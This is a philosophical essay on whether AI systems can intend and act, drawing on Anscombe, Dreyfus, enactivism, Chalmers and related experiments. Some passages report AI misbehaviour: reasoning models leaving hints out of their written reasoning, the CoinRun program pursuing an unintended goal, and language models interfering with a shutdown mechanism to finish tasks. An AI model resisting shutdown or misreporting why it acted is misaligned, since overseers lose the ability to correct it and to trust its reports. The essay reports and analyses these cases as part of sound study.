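*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models that produce long written reasoning. The researchers put a hint about the answer into a question and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

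### Stockings and photographs

People leave things out too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shares choosing each pair, from left to right, were 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent, so position made a large difference. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to the models that noticed an injection and guessed "apple".

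In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, or at most 26 per cent if we count those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none.

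The disowned-word experiment had nearly the opposite result. Most people accepted the outcome after Johansson and colleagues changed it, but the models Lindsey's team tested mostly rejected a changed outcome until the researchers also changed the record of what came before. This difference isn't enough to conclude that models know their own minds better than people do, because "bread" was a bizarre answer, whereas two faces can be similar, and Lindsey's team asked the models directly whether there had been an accident.

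### Wrong about what?

Neither of the human experiments shows that people don't know what they are doing. The shopper who picked the right-hand pair knew that she was picking it and that she was trying to pick the best. She was wrong about what had made it seem the best. In Anscombe's terms, this was a mistake about a cause, and first-person authority over intentions never covered causes of that kind.

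Davidson held that a reason is itself a cause, which complicates the case. The shopper's claim that she chose the pair for its finer knit is false if the knit played no part in her choice. But it may have played a part. The pair's position could have led her to believe that its knit was finer, and this belief, together with her wish for good stockings, could have led her to choose it. Her stated reason would then be correct, even though she was wrong about where it came from.

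The photograph experiment is more troubling, because people misreported the choice itself. But they did so afterwards, about an unimportant decision they had no plans to act on. They presumably knew which face they were pointing to at the time. The experiment gives good reason to distrust people's reports of their past intentions, which courts often rely on, but much less reason to doubt someone who says she is now on her way to fetch her camera.

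When a model leaves a hint out of its written reasoning, the omission could resemble either kind of mistake, or neither. If the hint made option C seem better supported, the written argument for C leaves out a cause, as the shopper did. If the model chose C *because the hint said so* and then built an argument to fit, the argument gives the wrong reason for the choice. The omission would be neither kind of mistake if the model were like a student who copies an answer from her neighbour and then writes out a proof. She knows she copied, and she is concealing that. The written reasoning could be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to find out when the model settled on C, and whether anything in the argument could still have changed its choice.

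The same care applies to the disk-space agent's report that it deleted the archive "to free disk space". The file's place at the top of the list may have partly caused the agent to choose it, but the agent's stated aim could still be correct.

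## Does an agent need a body that senses and moves?

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty denied that skilled human action usually depends on a mental plan. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he observed that people go through a doorway without comparing its width with the width of their bodies. On his view, the body itself is directed at the doorway, with no prior plan. If he is right, engineers who search a network for a plan are wrong to assume that an intentional agent must have one. And if all action rests on bodily skill of this kind, a program without a body cannot act, whatever engineers find in its activations.

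A body, in this sense, is something that senses and moves, so that each movement changes what it senses next. A robot arm with a camera has one. The disk-space agent does not, because although it runs on chips that take up space and get hot, it cannot sense with them or move them. Animals' bodies also have to keep themselves alive, which raises separate questions about where goals come from.

### Skill without a plan

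Merleau-Ponty called the directedness of skilled movement *motor intentionality*. Part of his evidence was Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury from the First World War. Schneider could slap the spot where a mosquito was biting him, but he could not point to it when a doctor asked. Merleau-Ponty concluded that reaching for a place does not depend on first representing where it is. The philosopher Jensen objects that Merleau-Ponty inconsistently treats Schneider's motor intentionality as both intact and impaired.

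The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Intelligence without representation* (2002), used Merleau-Ponty's ideas to argue that we can explain learning and skilful action without representations in the mind or brain. With practice, people become ready to respond to more of what a situation offers, without needing to store the skill as a set of facts. They also tend to move towards a better grip on things, as gallery visitors step back from a large painting until they can see it well. Dreyfus had similarly written in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) that "coping does not require a mental representation of its goal". Passengers in a crowded lift, for example, shuffle until they are a customary distance apart, though none planned to and few could say what the distance is.

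Dreyfus thought nobody could write this know-how down for a computer. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he considered someone betting on a horse race. The horse's age and record usually matter, but an allergy to goldenrod could decide the race if goldenrod grows by the track. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but the program would then need another rule for when allergies matter, and a further rule for applying that one. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved, through their bodies, in situations where some things stand out as important.

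### From people to every possible agent

An argument that machines without bodies cannot act would go roughly like this:

1. Skilled human movement needs no representation of its goal.
2. People's deliberate actions depend on such skills, including the skill of noticing what matters.
3. People acquire these skills by sensing and moving.
4. Therefore, nothing without a body that senses and moves can act.

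The argument draws a conclusion about everything from premises about people, so it also needs the premise that there is no other way to become able to notice what matters. Dreyfus's regress rules out a program that works from written facts and rules, but not a neural network that learns from examples. Dreyfus himself used such networks to model how people could have skills without representations. It is therefore still an open question whether a network could learn what matters from something other than bodily experience.

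The first premise is also doubtful. A tennis player may be unaware of any plan as she returns a serve, but her brain could still represent where the ball will land. Even if it does not, the stroke is intentional by Anscombe's test, because she can say why she stepped back. Dreyfus may have shown that intentional action does not need a prior plan, but it doesn't follow that it needs a body.

### Two kittens in a carousel

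In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movements carried the other one round. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten could change what it saw by taking steps. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and an apparent drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had only ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

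*Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites this experiment in arguing that AI systems should learn by acting on their surroundings. In a 1970 follow-up that strengthened the case, Hein and colleagues let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. The kitten passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second, so a general fear of moving could not explain the failure.

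But other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In a 1988 study by Richard Walk and colleagues, kittens could not walk around but had something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, which suggests that the riders in the carousel may have been less attentive. Walk's kittens could still move their heads, so the experiment does not show that kittens can learn this without moving at all.

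At most, then, a cat needs to move itself to develop certain visual skills. That would not make movement part of what agency is, because a kitten that could not see the drop could still set off across the glass to get somewhere.

A language model that learns to continue text written by other people is a little like the kitten that rides in the experiment. When developers then train it on tasks with tools, its own commands change what it reads next, as the walking kitten's steps changed what it saw. Training with tools might produce skills that learning to continue text cannot, and an engineer could test this without deciding whether either model is an agent.

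### Moving by sight

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, lost his sense of touch and of where his limbs are when he was 19, after a viral infection. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (Miall, Kitchen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the loss covers everything below his collar. He still feels pain and temperature there, and the nerves that drive his muscles are intact. At first he could not control his movements, but *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that he taught himself to do so over several years by watching his limbs and concentrating. He then walked unaided for many years.

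Miall's team tested Waterman at the age of 61, along with two women who had similar losses. Each held the handle of a robot arm and tried to move a cursor quickly to a target 20 centimetres away, while the robot pushed the handle sideways with a force that increased with the handle's speed. All three corrected their errors from one attempt to the next by watching the cursor. They could also tell which way the robot was pushing as well as healthy people could when the cursor was visible, but needed a stronger push to tell the direction when it was hidden.

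Moving this way takes constant effort. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, Waterman has to plan and attend to everything he does, even sitting, and a head cold can force him to go to bed because he cannot move if he cannot think.

Waterman represents what he is going to do and supervises each step, which Dreyfus said skilled people do not do. Yet nobody would say that he picks up a cup less intentionally than other people. This is strong evidence against the view that every intentional action rests on unplanned bodily skill, at least for the movements he now has to supervise. Anscombe thought people know without observation both where their limbs are and what they are about to do with them. Waterman's case separates the two, because he has to look to find out where his legs are but knows without looking what he is about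 to do with them.

A defender of Merleau-Ponty can reply that the case shows how much the rest of us rely on skills that need no planning. That seems right. Waterman also had 19 years of ordinary movement to draw on, and he still has a body he can see and control. The two women never walked unaided again, so we should not assume that anyone with his condition could learn what he did.

### Acting through an implant

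If an agent has to move its body, a completely paralysed person should be unable to act. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes work with a man whose motor neurone disease had left him unable to control even his eyes reliably. Surgeons implanted two arrays of 64 electrodes in the parts of his brain that control movement. The researchers first asked him to try to move, or imagine moving, his hand, tongue or foot, but found no consistent signal. They then turned the firing rate of some of his brain cells into a tone and asked him to raise or lower it.

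On the 98th day after the operation, he matched the target tone for the first time. By day 106 he was choosing letters, using a high tone for "yes" and a low one for "no". He produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days when he used the speller, at about one character a minute. He asked for goulash soup and a beer, and invited his four-year-old son to watch a Disney film with him.

Some researchers have suggested that goal-directed thinking dies out in people who can no longer make anything happen. In *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) argue that this hypothesis needs reformulating, because one patient who learned a new way to communicate after becoming completely paralysed would be enough to refute it. They add that the length of the paralysis may matter. The man they discuss had gone only about four months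 without a reliable way to communicate, so his case does not show what would happen after ten years.

Other implants work much faster. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours. It turned his attempts to speak into text at an average of 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job. But he can still move his face and eyes, so he is a weaker example of action without movement. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a man with a spinal injury steered a virtual drone through rings using finger movements that a computer decoded from his brain signals.

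These cases show that a person can act without moving any part of the body. But all these people had used their bodies for years before the paralysis, so the cases don't show that a body was never needed. The man with the speller gained control only once he could hear the effect of what he was doing, which suggests that feedback matters more than muscles.

### A thinker with no senses

Nobody has found a person who never had any senses, so we can only settle by argument whether such a being could think. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the view that it could, and calls such a being a *pure thinker*. The closest earlier idea is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence suspended in space, seeing nothing and with no part of his body touching any other. Avicenna thought that the man would still affirm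 that he exists.

Chalmers starts with a system that thinks only about arithmetic, perhaps proving that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a system, and he holds that we should accept what we can conceive of as possible unless we have a reason not to. He then looks for such reasons. One would be that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, and another that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes or movement. He finds that the evidence supports these claims only for *some* concepts and *some* thinking. For example, the concept "red" may depend on the senses, but "two" probably does not.

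An opponent could reply that we are only conceiving of a system that manipulates symbols and calling it thinking. Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument, and he accepts that a human born without any senses would very probably never develop thought. But it seems that anyone who says *all* thought needs senses has to explain why arithmetic needs them.

A pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, walking or dancing, or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could exchange text with people, Chalmers thinks it could learn about particular things in the world, much as we learn about Barack Obama from newspapers. He argues that a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models don't think, though he does not claim that they do.

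To form its intention, the disk-space agent would need concepts such as those of a file, its size and what depends on it. These are much more like "two" than like "dancing", so if Chalmers is right, the agent's lack of eyes and hands would not prevent it from having them. Thinking with these concepts would still not amount to acting.

### A server as surroundings

Some researchers think software can already have something like a body. Paolo's team count anything as embodied if it can perceive its environment, interact with it and learn from it. Their example is an intelligent router, which senses the traffic on a network, directs it and adapts to it. In 2024 they thought language models were too static to qualify, but they expected future personal assistants to be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm".

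The disk-space agent fits much of this description, since deleting a file changes the disk readings it takes in next. It fits the part about learning less well, because it adapts only through the text it accumulates. It is also fair to object that this stretches the word "embodied" until it means little more than "interactive", but that objection is only about the word. Anyone who thinks agency requires a body still has to explain what a hand contributes to agency that a delete command does not.

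In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Miller (2025) defines agency as the capacity to act with an expected outcome in mind and to compare that outcome with what happens. When an animal's brain sends a command to its muscles, it also sends a copy to its sensory systems, which predict what the movement will feel like. The animal can then distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events, and improve its aim when a prediction fails.

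Miller then distinguishes three conditions. A thing that occupies space *is* a body. It *has* a body if it can also sense the external world, and it is *embodied* if it can also directly control the movement of some physical objects. The objects need not be attached to it, so a paralysed person who steers a distant robot through an implant is embodied. A completely paralysed person without an implant has a body but is not embodied.

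The crucial case is a brain in a vat that receives signals from a simulated world. Miller denies that the brain is embodied, since it controls nothing physical, but accepts that it is an agent, because the simulated world is outside it and can surprise it. A dreamer, by contrast, produces both the act and its consequences, so the dreamer's expectations cannot be wrong. Miller concludes that agency requires a *sense* of embodiment but not a body.

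If the feedback argument works, it shows only that an agent needs something outside itself that it can affect and that can correct it, which is weaker than this conclusion. Miller sometimes uses "sense of embodiment" to mean just that, in which case the disk-space agent could have one by reading the results of its commands. Elsewhere Miller requires the agent to *believe* it is embodied. The feedback argument doesn't support this stronger requirement, which would also exclude any animal too simple to have beliefs about its body.

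An agent may not even need feedback. Anscombe's builder, who directs the work by giving orders, gets no reports from the site. Miller allows that someone can intentionally score a basket blindfolded without ever learning that the ball went in, but holds that a person who lost *all* sensation would stop being an agent. It seems more natural to say that she could still act for a while but would gradually get worse at it. Plausibly, agents acquire and keep their skills through feedback, as the man with the speller did, but not every action involves it.

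### Robots and Dreyfus

Chalmers reports that models trained only on text have proved surprisingly easy to adapt to bodily action with brief further training. This would be unexpected if know-how depended on having a body. He also describes work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models trained on text about colours or directions organise these concepts in nearly the same way as models trained on both text and images.

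Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is an early example of a robot control model trained on text and images from the web. Its developers trained it to output arm movements in the same form as words. When they asked which of several objects could be used as a hammer, it chose a rock. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data.

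Results like these count against one prediction that people drew from Dreyfus, that machines without human bodies would never pick out what matters in an ordinary room. They barely weaken his argument against relying on rules. RT-2 learned from examples, as he thought people do, rather than from a written list of facts about hammers, so its success is some evidence that he was right to reject that way of building such a machine.

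His claim that skill needs no representations is separate, and an engineer could test it on a robot. If changing an internal pattern that stands for the rock made the robot's arm reach for a different object, the robot would be using a representation of its goal, though people might still act skillfully without one.

It is harder to tell whether the robot has found a substitute for bodily experience or has borrowed ours. People with bodies wrote the text and took the pictures that the robot learned from, and Chalmers suggests that training on text may supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought essential. The robot's skill would then come partly from human bodily experience, but the robot could still have that skill, just as someone who learned to cook from her grandmother can cook.

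Dreyfus could fall back on a distinction between doing a task well and caring about the result. A robot that carries a dirty mug to the sink has picked out what is relevant to a task that somebody gave it. The person who lives there wants the kitchen clean because she has to eat in it. The robot's skill at tidying, however great, would not show that the state of the kitchen matters to the robot.

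## Must an agent be alive, or have goals of its own?

Philosophers and biologists of the *enactive* school hold that minds grow out of the activity of staying alive. They think the state of the kitchen can matter to the person who lives there but not to the robot, because only she has to keep herself alive. On this view, a bacterium is an agent and a language model is not, no matter how many tasks the model can do.

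### Doing something by itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, compared the definitions of "agent" that roboticists, computer scientists and biologists were using. Most relied on words such as "goal" and "action", which need explaining just as badly. What the definitions had in common was a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. Barandiaran and his co-authors turned this into three conditions:

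- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to decide where it ends.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its exchange with its surroundings and does not merely undergo it.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates that exchange by norms that it generates itself, and it can fail by those norms.

They think a system needs all three, and they use simple cases to show how each can be missing:

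| Case | Individual? | Source of the exchange? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that benefits from passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is hard to pin down. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still flying somewhere. Measuring which side influences the other more doesn't work either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent changes the *conditions* of the exchange:

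**dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)**

**dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)**

**Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q**

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because each state changes in response to both. The equation for p is one-sided because, for a time T, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down.

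### The bacterium and the thermostat

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims fairly straight for a moment, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so on average it moves towards the source. It responds only to whether the concentration is rising or falling, and it has no map and can't detect its own position.

The bacterium is an individual because its chemistry builds the membrane around it, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so they can keep reacting. It is a source of the exchange because it changes how its flagella turn, and so what it swims into. Its norm comes from its need for sugar to keep rebuilding itself. Without food, its chemistry runs down and it falls apart. Enactivists call this permanent risk *precariousness*, and they think it makes sugar good *for the bacterium*, regardless of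 what a biologist watching it thinks.

A thermostat meets the asymmetry condition reasonably well, since the position of its switch determines whether the boiler runs. But a factory made it, screws hold it together, and its owner chose the temperature. If the room freezes, the thermostat is not harmed. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people *accord* an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply this distinction to robots, which people call agents because the parts are bolted together and the whole does something useful.

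*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), written for researchers who train machines by reward, states the conditions more loosely. A thermostat has agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a thermostat meets these conditions always depends on a frame of reference. For example, one engineer could draw the boundary around the switch alone, while another could include the boiler and radiators.

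The enactive definition leaves less room for such choices. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. The sugar is not part of the bacterium, because it does not depend on the bacterium. Gut bacteria are a harder case, because they live on what their host eats and make vitamins that the host uses. But Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-maintaining systems to overlap, so the bacterium and the larger system it forms with its host could both be individuals. An observer would choose which one to study, but that choice would not create either of them.

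This definition doesn't mention cells. Barandiaran and his co-authors say that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, and that the processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. They need this flexibility to account for people. A hunger striker acts against her own survival, so if all norms came from metabolism, her refusal of food would be a failure. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains that people also sustain a network of habits, and with it an identity that has its own norms. For example, someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right. The hunger striker may likewise be keeping a commitment that makes her who she is. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, along which goals replace equilibria. A marble that settles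 at the bottom of a bowl has reached an equilibrium but not a goal, because it could not have failed.

It is disputed whether an agent must generate its own norms or only have them. Barandiaran and his colleagues argue that if an observer has to supply an agent's identity, then something must supply the observer's identity too, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must exist without an observer defining them, but not that every agent must be one of them, because the regress stops once it reaches a living engineer. People could also install a goal in a machine that then governs what the machine does whether or not anyone is watching. The machine would not have generated this norm itself, but the norm would not exist only in an observer's judgement either.

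### A library that talks

When Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models, they accept that the models could comfortably count as agents under a rival theory, which holds that having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. They think that theory is too broad, because it does not explain what makes some of a system's outputs actions.

On **individuality**, they find it difficult even to say what the system is. It could be the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, or the chips, which are the same whatever they compute. None of these makes or repairs itself. Using a model also leaves no trace in it, apart from the text that goes back in as input.

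On **normativity**, they argue that a model risks nothing by answering badly. Engineers chose which error training reduces, and that error plays no part in how the model runs afterwards. They add that a model can find its mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted. This last point is out of date, since models that reason in writing often reject a step and try another without being asked. But they could reply that the standard a model applies still came from its training.

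They say that language models fail the **asymmetry** condition only partially. A bare model only responds to a prompt, like a ball pushed down a slope. They recognise that this changes when developers add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools or other models to work with, because the model's outputs then help determine what it responds to next. In their view, tools and tasks do nothing to help a model meet the other two conditions.

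Barandiaran and Almendros compared a bare model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison slightly supports the other side, because Leonard acts intentionally with the help of his notes, so relying on written text for memory does not prevent a system from acting. They also argued that errors build up when no person catches them, so that even a 98 per cent accurate cook could end up with eggshells and salt in a cake. Language-model agents have become much more reliable since then, but they did not base their case on performance.

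Barandiaran and Almendros classify language models as *interlocutor automata* rather than agents. They distinguish an *action*, which the agent itself defines, from an *operation*, which someone else defines by its end state. Summarising a report is an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does. An *automaton* can carry out long series of operations unsupervised, but it cannot set its own norms. They call language models interlocutors because the models hold conversations and also stand between readers and most of what people have written, like a library that talks. The models' outputs have the structure of purposeful speech because the training text expressed people's purposes. Further training keeps the outputs within bounds that people accept.

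This description fits some behaviour better than the rest. When Claude chose a rhyme in advance and wrote towards it, the chosen word governed the words before it, so something like a purpose was at work while it wrote the line. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that Claude had no concern for whether the line succeeded. Their case against calling this purposeful then depends almost entirely on concern, and so on precariousness.

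They also allow that if "autonomous agent" just means a system that efficiently performs many tasks in sequence, language models may already deserve the name. Part of their disagreement with engineers is therefore about the word "agent", but whether a machine can intend anything is a substantive question. Here the bacterium is a counterexample to the view that the enactivist's three conditions are sufficient for intention. It meets all three, yet nobody can ask it Anscombe's question "Why?", and it has no description under which it swims towards the sugar. At most, the conditions are necessary for intentional agency, and that needs a separate argument.

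### Talking with something to lose

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann make one such argument about language in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They hold that language is a way of acting, not a finished thing that data could capture. People in conversation use their bodies, take part in an exchange that none of them controls, and have something to lose. Birhane and McGann think that language models lack this *embodiment, participation and precariousness*, and that current designs probably cannot supply them.

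Barandiaran and Almendros describe participation in a similar way. They treat a question as half of an act that somebody else completes by answering, so a conversation is more like a dance than like chess by post. A person who talks to a chatbot imagines the missing partner, as people do when they rehearse an argument with an absent friend, except that the chatbot's replies come from outside the person's head.

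A person who gives false assurances can lose a friend or a job, while a model that gives them loses nothing, though the company that runs it may. But people can also mean what they say when little is at stake. A traveller who gives a stranger directions to the station intends to help him, even if she will never meet him again and would face no penalty for getting it wrong. An enactivist can answer that she learned to talk in a life where words had consequences. That answer concerns how people come to have intentions, and a machine might come to have them in some other way.

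Chess by post is also a poor example of something less than action, because each player intends every move even though they never see each other.

### On whose behalf?

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023) puts the case against machines more strongly. He argues that organisms have a goal nobody set for them, to go on existing, because they manufacture themselves. He writes that an algorithm acts on behalf of some real agent "or it does not act at all", since its instructions, objectives and data all come from people.

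He draws two further contrasts. In an organism, the chemical code is inseparable from the material that carries it out, whereas engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. An organism also lives in a *large world*, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are not clearly defined, whereas he thinks an algorithm's world consists entirely of well-defined data. The second contrast looks weaker for a language-model agent on the open internet. It receives its data as well-defined tokens, but the tokens may come from a misleading email or a vague request, and the agent has to work out what the problem is.

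The argument about goals does not depend on biology. Suppose the disk-space agent decides, without being told, to sort the files by size. The sorting makes sense only because the agent is looking for space, and it is looking for space only because the administrator wants some. On this view all the machine's purposes come from people, however many steps it works out for itself. If we kept asking "Why?", the answers would end with something the administrator wants, whereas for the man at Anscombe's pump they end with something he wants himself, good men in power.

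A human technician's answers could also end with "because the administrator asked me to", and she would still free the space intentionally. A defender of the argument has to add that she accepted the request for some reason of her own, perhaps to keep her job. This shifts the argument from where a goal came from to what motivates the agent to pursue it now.

Dennett argued in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) that an agent's origins don't settle whether its goals are its own. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep until then in a capsule. To protect the capsule, she builds a robot that can move it, find energy and avoid danger. Because she can't foresee every threat, the robot has to work out goals for itself, including when to cooperate with the robots that guard other sleepers. Dennett compared the robot to human bodies, which biologists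 such as Richard Dawkins describe as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of genes. He concluded that if the robot's goals are only borrowed from the sleeper because she built it, then our goals are borrowed too.

Evolution has no purposes to pass on, while the sleeper does. But it is strange to think that people own their goals only because the process that gave them those goals had no purpose. Parents would not love their children any less if a designer had deliberately arranged for them to do so.

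Dennett's reply therefore seriously weakens the claim that goals from outside cannot be an agent's own. It does much less to weaken the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, who derive a bacterium's norms from how it is organised now. If chemists assembled a working bacterium molecule by molecule, it would need sugar as much as any other bacterium, and it would be an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Jaeger may have to agree, since he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. The people in that laboratory would have made it for their own purposes. Even on his view, it seems that present machines fail to qualify as agents because of how they are built, not because somebody built them.

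Training can also give a machine a goal that its makers did not intend. Once the CoinRun program had run past the coin, its jumps over obstacles no longer served the purpose people had for it, but they did help it reach the end of the level. Because the program adjusted to each new obstacle, this would be an odd kind of malfunction, unlike a thermostat that sticks at 30 degrees. The case shows that a machine sometimes pursues something other than what its makers wanted, though it does not show that reaching the end mattered to the program.

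### Goals enough?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that agents need goals but sets a lower standard for having them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after some of them, and changes so as to get more reward in future. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Their outputs affect what happens to them next, and they learn which outputs to produce from the results of earlier ones. He thinks that if a program also uses a model of its environment to compare possible futures before it acts, we may reasonably describe it as acting for reasons.

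A child who reaches for something sweet wants it, even though genes largely determine which tastes babies find pleasant. This is a reply to the objection Barandiaran and Almendros would raise, that engineers choose the reward. Butlin's view also explains the difference between a chess program with a fixed table of moves and one that learned to play, since success shaped only the second program's moves.

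Butlin's view gives a mixed result for the disk-space agent. Its developers trained the underlying model on graded tasks, so the results of its past outputs helped shape it. On the server, though, its parameters no longer change. It responds to the result of one command when it outputs the next, but losing the records will not alter how it treats archives tomorrow unless someone trains it again or it keeps a note. One could ask Butlin whether an agent must still be learning. That seems too much to require, because a person who became unable to form lasting memories could still go to the kitchen to make tea.

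Other replies aim to show that the enactive conditions can be stated without biology. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* starts from the premise that anything that lasts must stay within a limited range of states, as a fish must stay in water. This means it must avoid observations that are improbable for the kind of thing it is. The *surprise* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. A system usually cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise, either by revising its internal model or by acting to make its observations fit the model better.

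In this framework, a boundary is a set of states, called a *Markov blanket*, through which all influence between inside and outside passes. If we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. The blanket is a mathematical counterpart to individuality, and acting to stay within range is a counterpart to adaptive regulation. Barandiaran and Almendros call the approach relatively consistent with their own, though they note severe objections to equating the two approaches.

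The mathematics fits too many things. Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues, who defend the approach in *The Markov Blankets of Life* (2018), point out that it applies even to two pendulum clocks that swing in time because they hang from the same beam. They reserve autonomy for systems that can model the consequences of their possible actions. This excludes the clocks, but it makes autonomy depend on looking ahead rather than on being alive, so a planning program might qualify. The framework therefore supports the enactivists' concession that agency does not require living cells, but it leaves open whether a system that looks ahead also needs something to lose.

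A social version of the complaint is that people increasingly work alongside machines that divide up a job with them, keep track of what each side has done and adjust when plans change. A definition that requires metabolism would rule out every such machine as a partner before anyone had looked at how it behaves, and would need a good reason for doing so. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that they never required metabolism, but Apple may well meet their more abstract conditions, which a chatbot fails. Apple sells phones, uses the money to pay its staff and suppliers, and depends on them to make more phones. If any of this stopped for long, the rest would run down. Yet many people would find it easier to believe that the chatbot intended something than that Apple did.

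### A robot that has to keep itself going

If the trouble with machines is that they have nothing to lose, an engineer could try to build one that has something to lose. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, his "tortoises", which could return to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. This would not satisfy an enactivist, because anyone can recharge a tortoise a year after its battery goes flat, but nobody can restart a bacterium that has fallen apart. Barandiaran and colleagues also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole. They rule out regulation by a separate component with a fixed standard, such as a circuit that monitors the battery, because they count such a component as an outside constraint on the system.

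A more ambitious design would be a robot that made its own parts from materials it found, with each part wearing out unless the others kept replacing it. Under the 2009 definition, this robot would be an agent if it also adjusted its behaviour to keep that process going, whether or not it was alive. Jaeger would probably also require its software and material to be inseparable.

Software could partly sustain itself without a body. Suppose the disk-space agent had to earn the money for its own server by doing jobs for customers. If it worked poorly, it would lose customers and eventually be unable to pay for the server. Its work would keep it running, which would let it keep working. An enactivist could object that this work plays no part in making or repairing the agent's parameters, whereas a bacterium has to rebuild the machinery that feeds it. The objection that the parameter file would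 survive a shutdown and could be started again is weaker, because some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores and are still agents once they revive.

Safety is one reason not to build such machines. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature, since a system that creates its own norms might revolt. *Desire homuncularism*, an essay on Dennett's idea of "real caring", argues that an AI system that doesn't care about its goals is easier to shut down safely, and that one with "skin in the game" is more likely to fight for them. The shutdown experiments suggest that the essay is too hopeful about systems that don't care. Some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in most trials, although by the enactive account they had nothing to lose. The models seem to have tried to stay on in order to finish a task, the reverse of the bacterium's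 case, in which seeking sugar keeps it alive.

If the disk-space agent had to earn money to stay running, there would be two more answers to "Why?". It would delete the archive to free space, free the space to get paid, and get paid to stay running. But its commands, its internal plan and the way it adjusts to failure could all be the same as before. An enactivist has to explain why the two added purposes would make the deletion intentional when it wasn't before.

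## Does agency require conscious experience?

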